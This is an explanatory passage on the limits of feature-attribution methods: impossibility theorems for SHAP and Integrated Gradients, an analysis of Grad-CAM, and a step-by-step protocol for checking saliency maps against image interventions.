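Interventions may seem like a stopgap until somebody invents a better heatmap. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for one large family of methods, no way of reading the attributions can reliably predict how a model responds to a change. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a baseline:

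$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the baseline, for example an all-black image or the training set. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

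A model with one feature shows where the trouble comes from. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and take three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

| Model | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 | 1 | output rises |
| Reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat | 1 | no change |
| Climbs to 2 halfway and then falls steadily | 1 | output falls |

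Completeness forces all three attributions to be 1, so they cannot show what happens near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output is sensitive to this feature" and "it is not". They score a decision rule by how often it is right under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives two rates that add up to 1, and no rule based only on these attributions can guarantee a higher total. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the range of changes in question and a class of models flexible enough to vary freely there, such as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size.

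This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may not be the worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, for a family of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

The theorems do not directly cover Grad-CAM. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the heat before ReLU adds up to the score minus the bias, so the map is complete for the cells of the last convolutional layer, with all-zero feature maps as the baseline. But the part of the network after that layer is linear, and the theorems exclude linear models, for which most attribution methods give correct answers. The whole network, as a function of the pixels, is flexible enough for the theorems, but Grad-CAM does not divide the score among pixels. In networks such as VGG-16, the map need not be complete even for the cells.

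Grad-CAM can still fail even though the theorems don't cover it, for a simpler reason. The map depends only on the feature maps and gradients for one photograph. Two networks can agree on that photograph and on every slight variation of it, and so produce the same map, yet give different answers when the cow is on a beach. The map can't distinguish between them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on relevant inputs, as a well-designed intervention does.

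### A protocol for map and intervention together

1. **Turn the reading into a prediction.** For example: "Replacing the hottest fifth of the background will lower the 'cow' score by at least twice as much as replacing a cold region of the same size, in at least 70 of 100 images." Write it down, with the layer, the class and the replacements, before editing anything.
2. **Choose the images by a rule.** Include wrong predictions and score them separately. Keep some images aside for a second test.
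3. **Edit the hot region and a cold control region.** Match their size and shape, and use at least two replacements. Record the score of the runner-up class as well, since the answer depends on both.
4. **Report the result against the original criterion.** If it fails and a different setting looks better, test the new setting on the images kept aside.
5. **Swap whole backgrounds.** Use scenes from the same class and from other classes, and count how many more predictions change with the other classes. If possible, add real photographs of the object in unusual places.
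6. **Check how the background relates to the label.** A network that uses the background to correct for lighting or a watermark will also react to these edits, without having learned a shortcut.
7. **Investigate disagreements.** If the map is cold where an edit changes the answer, the network depends on something the map missed. If the map is hot where edits do nothing, look for duplicated evidence by removing several regions at once before concluding that the map is wrong.
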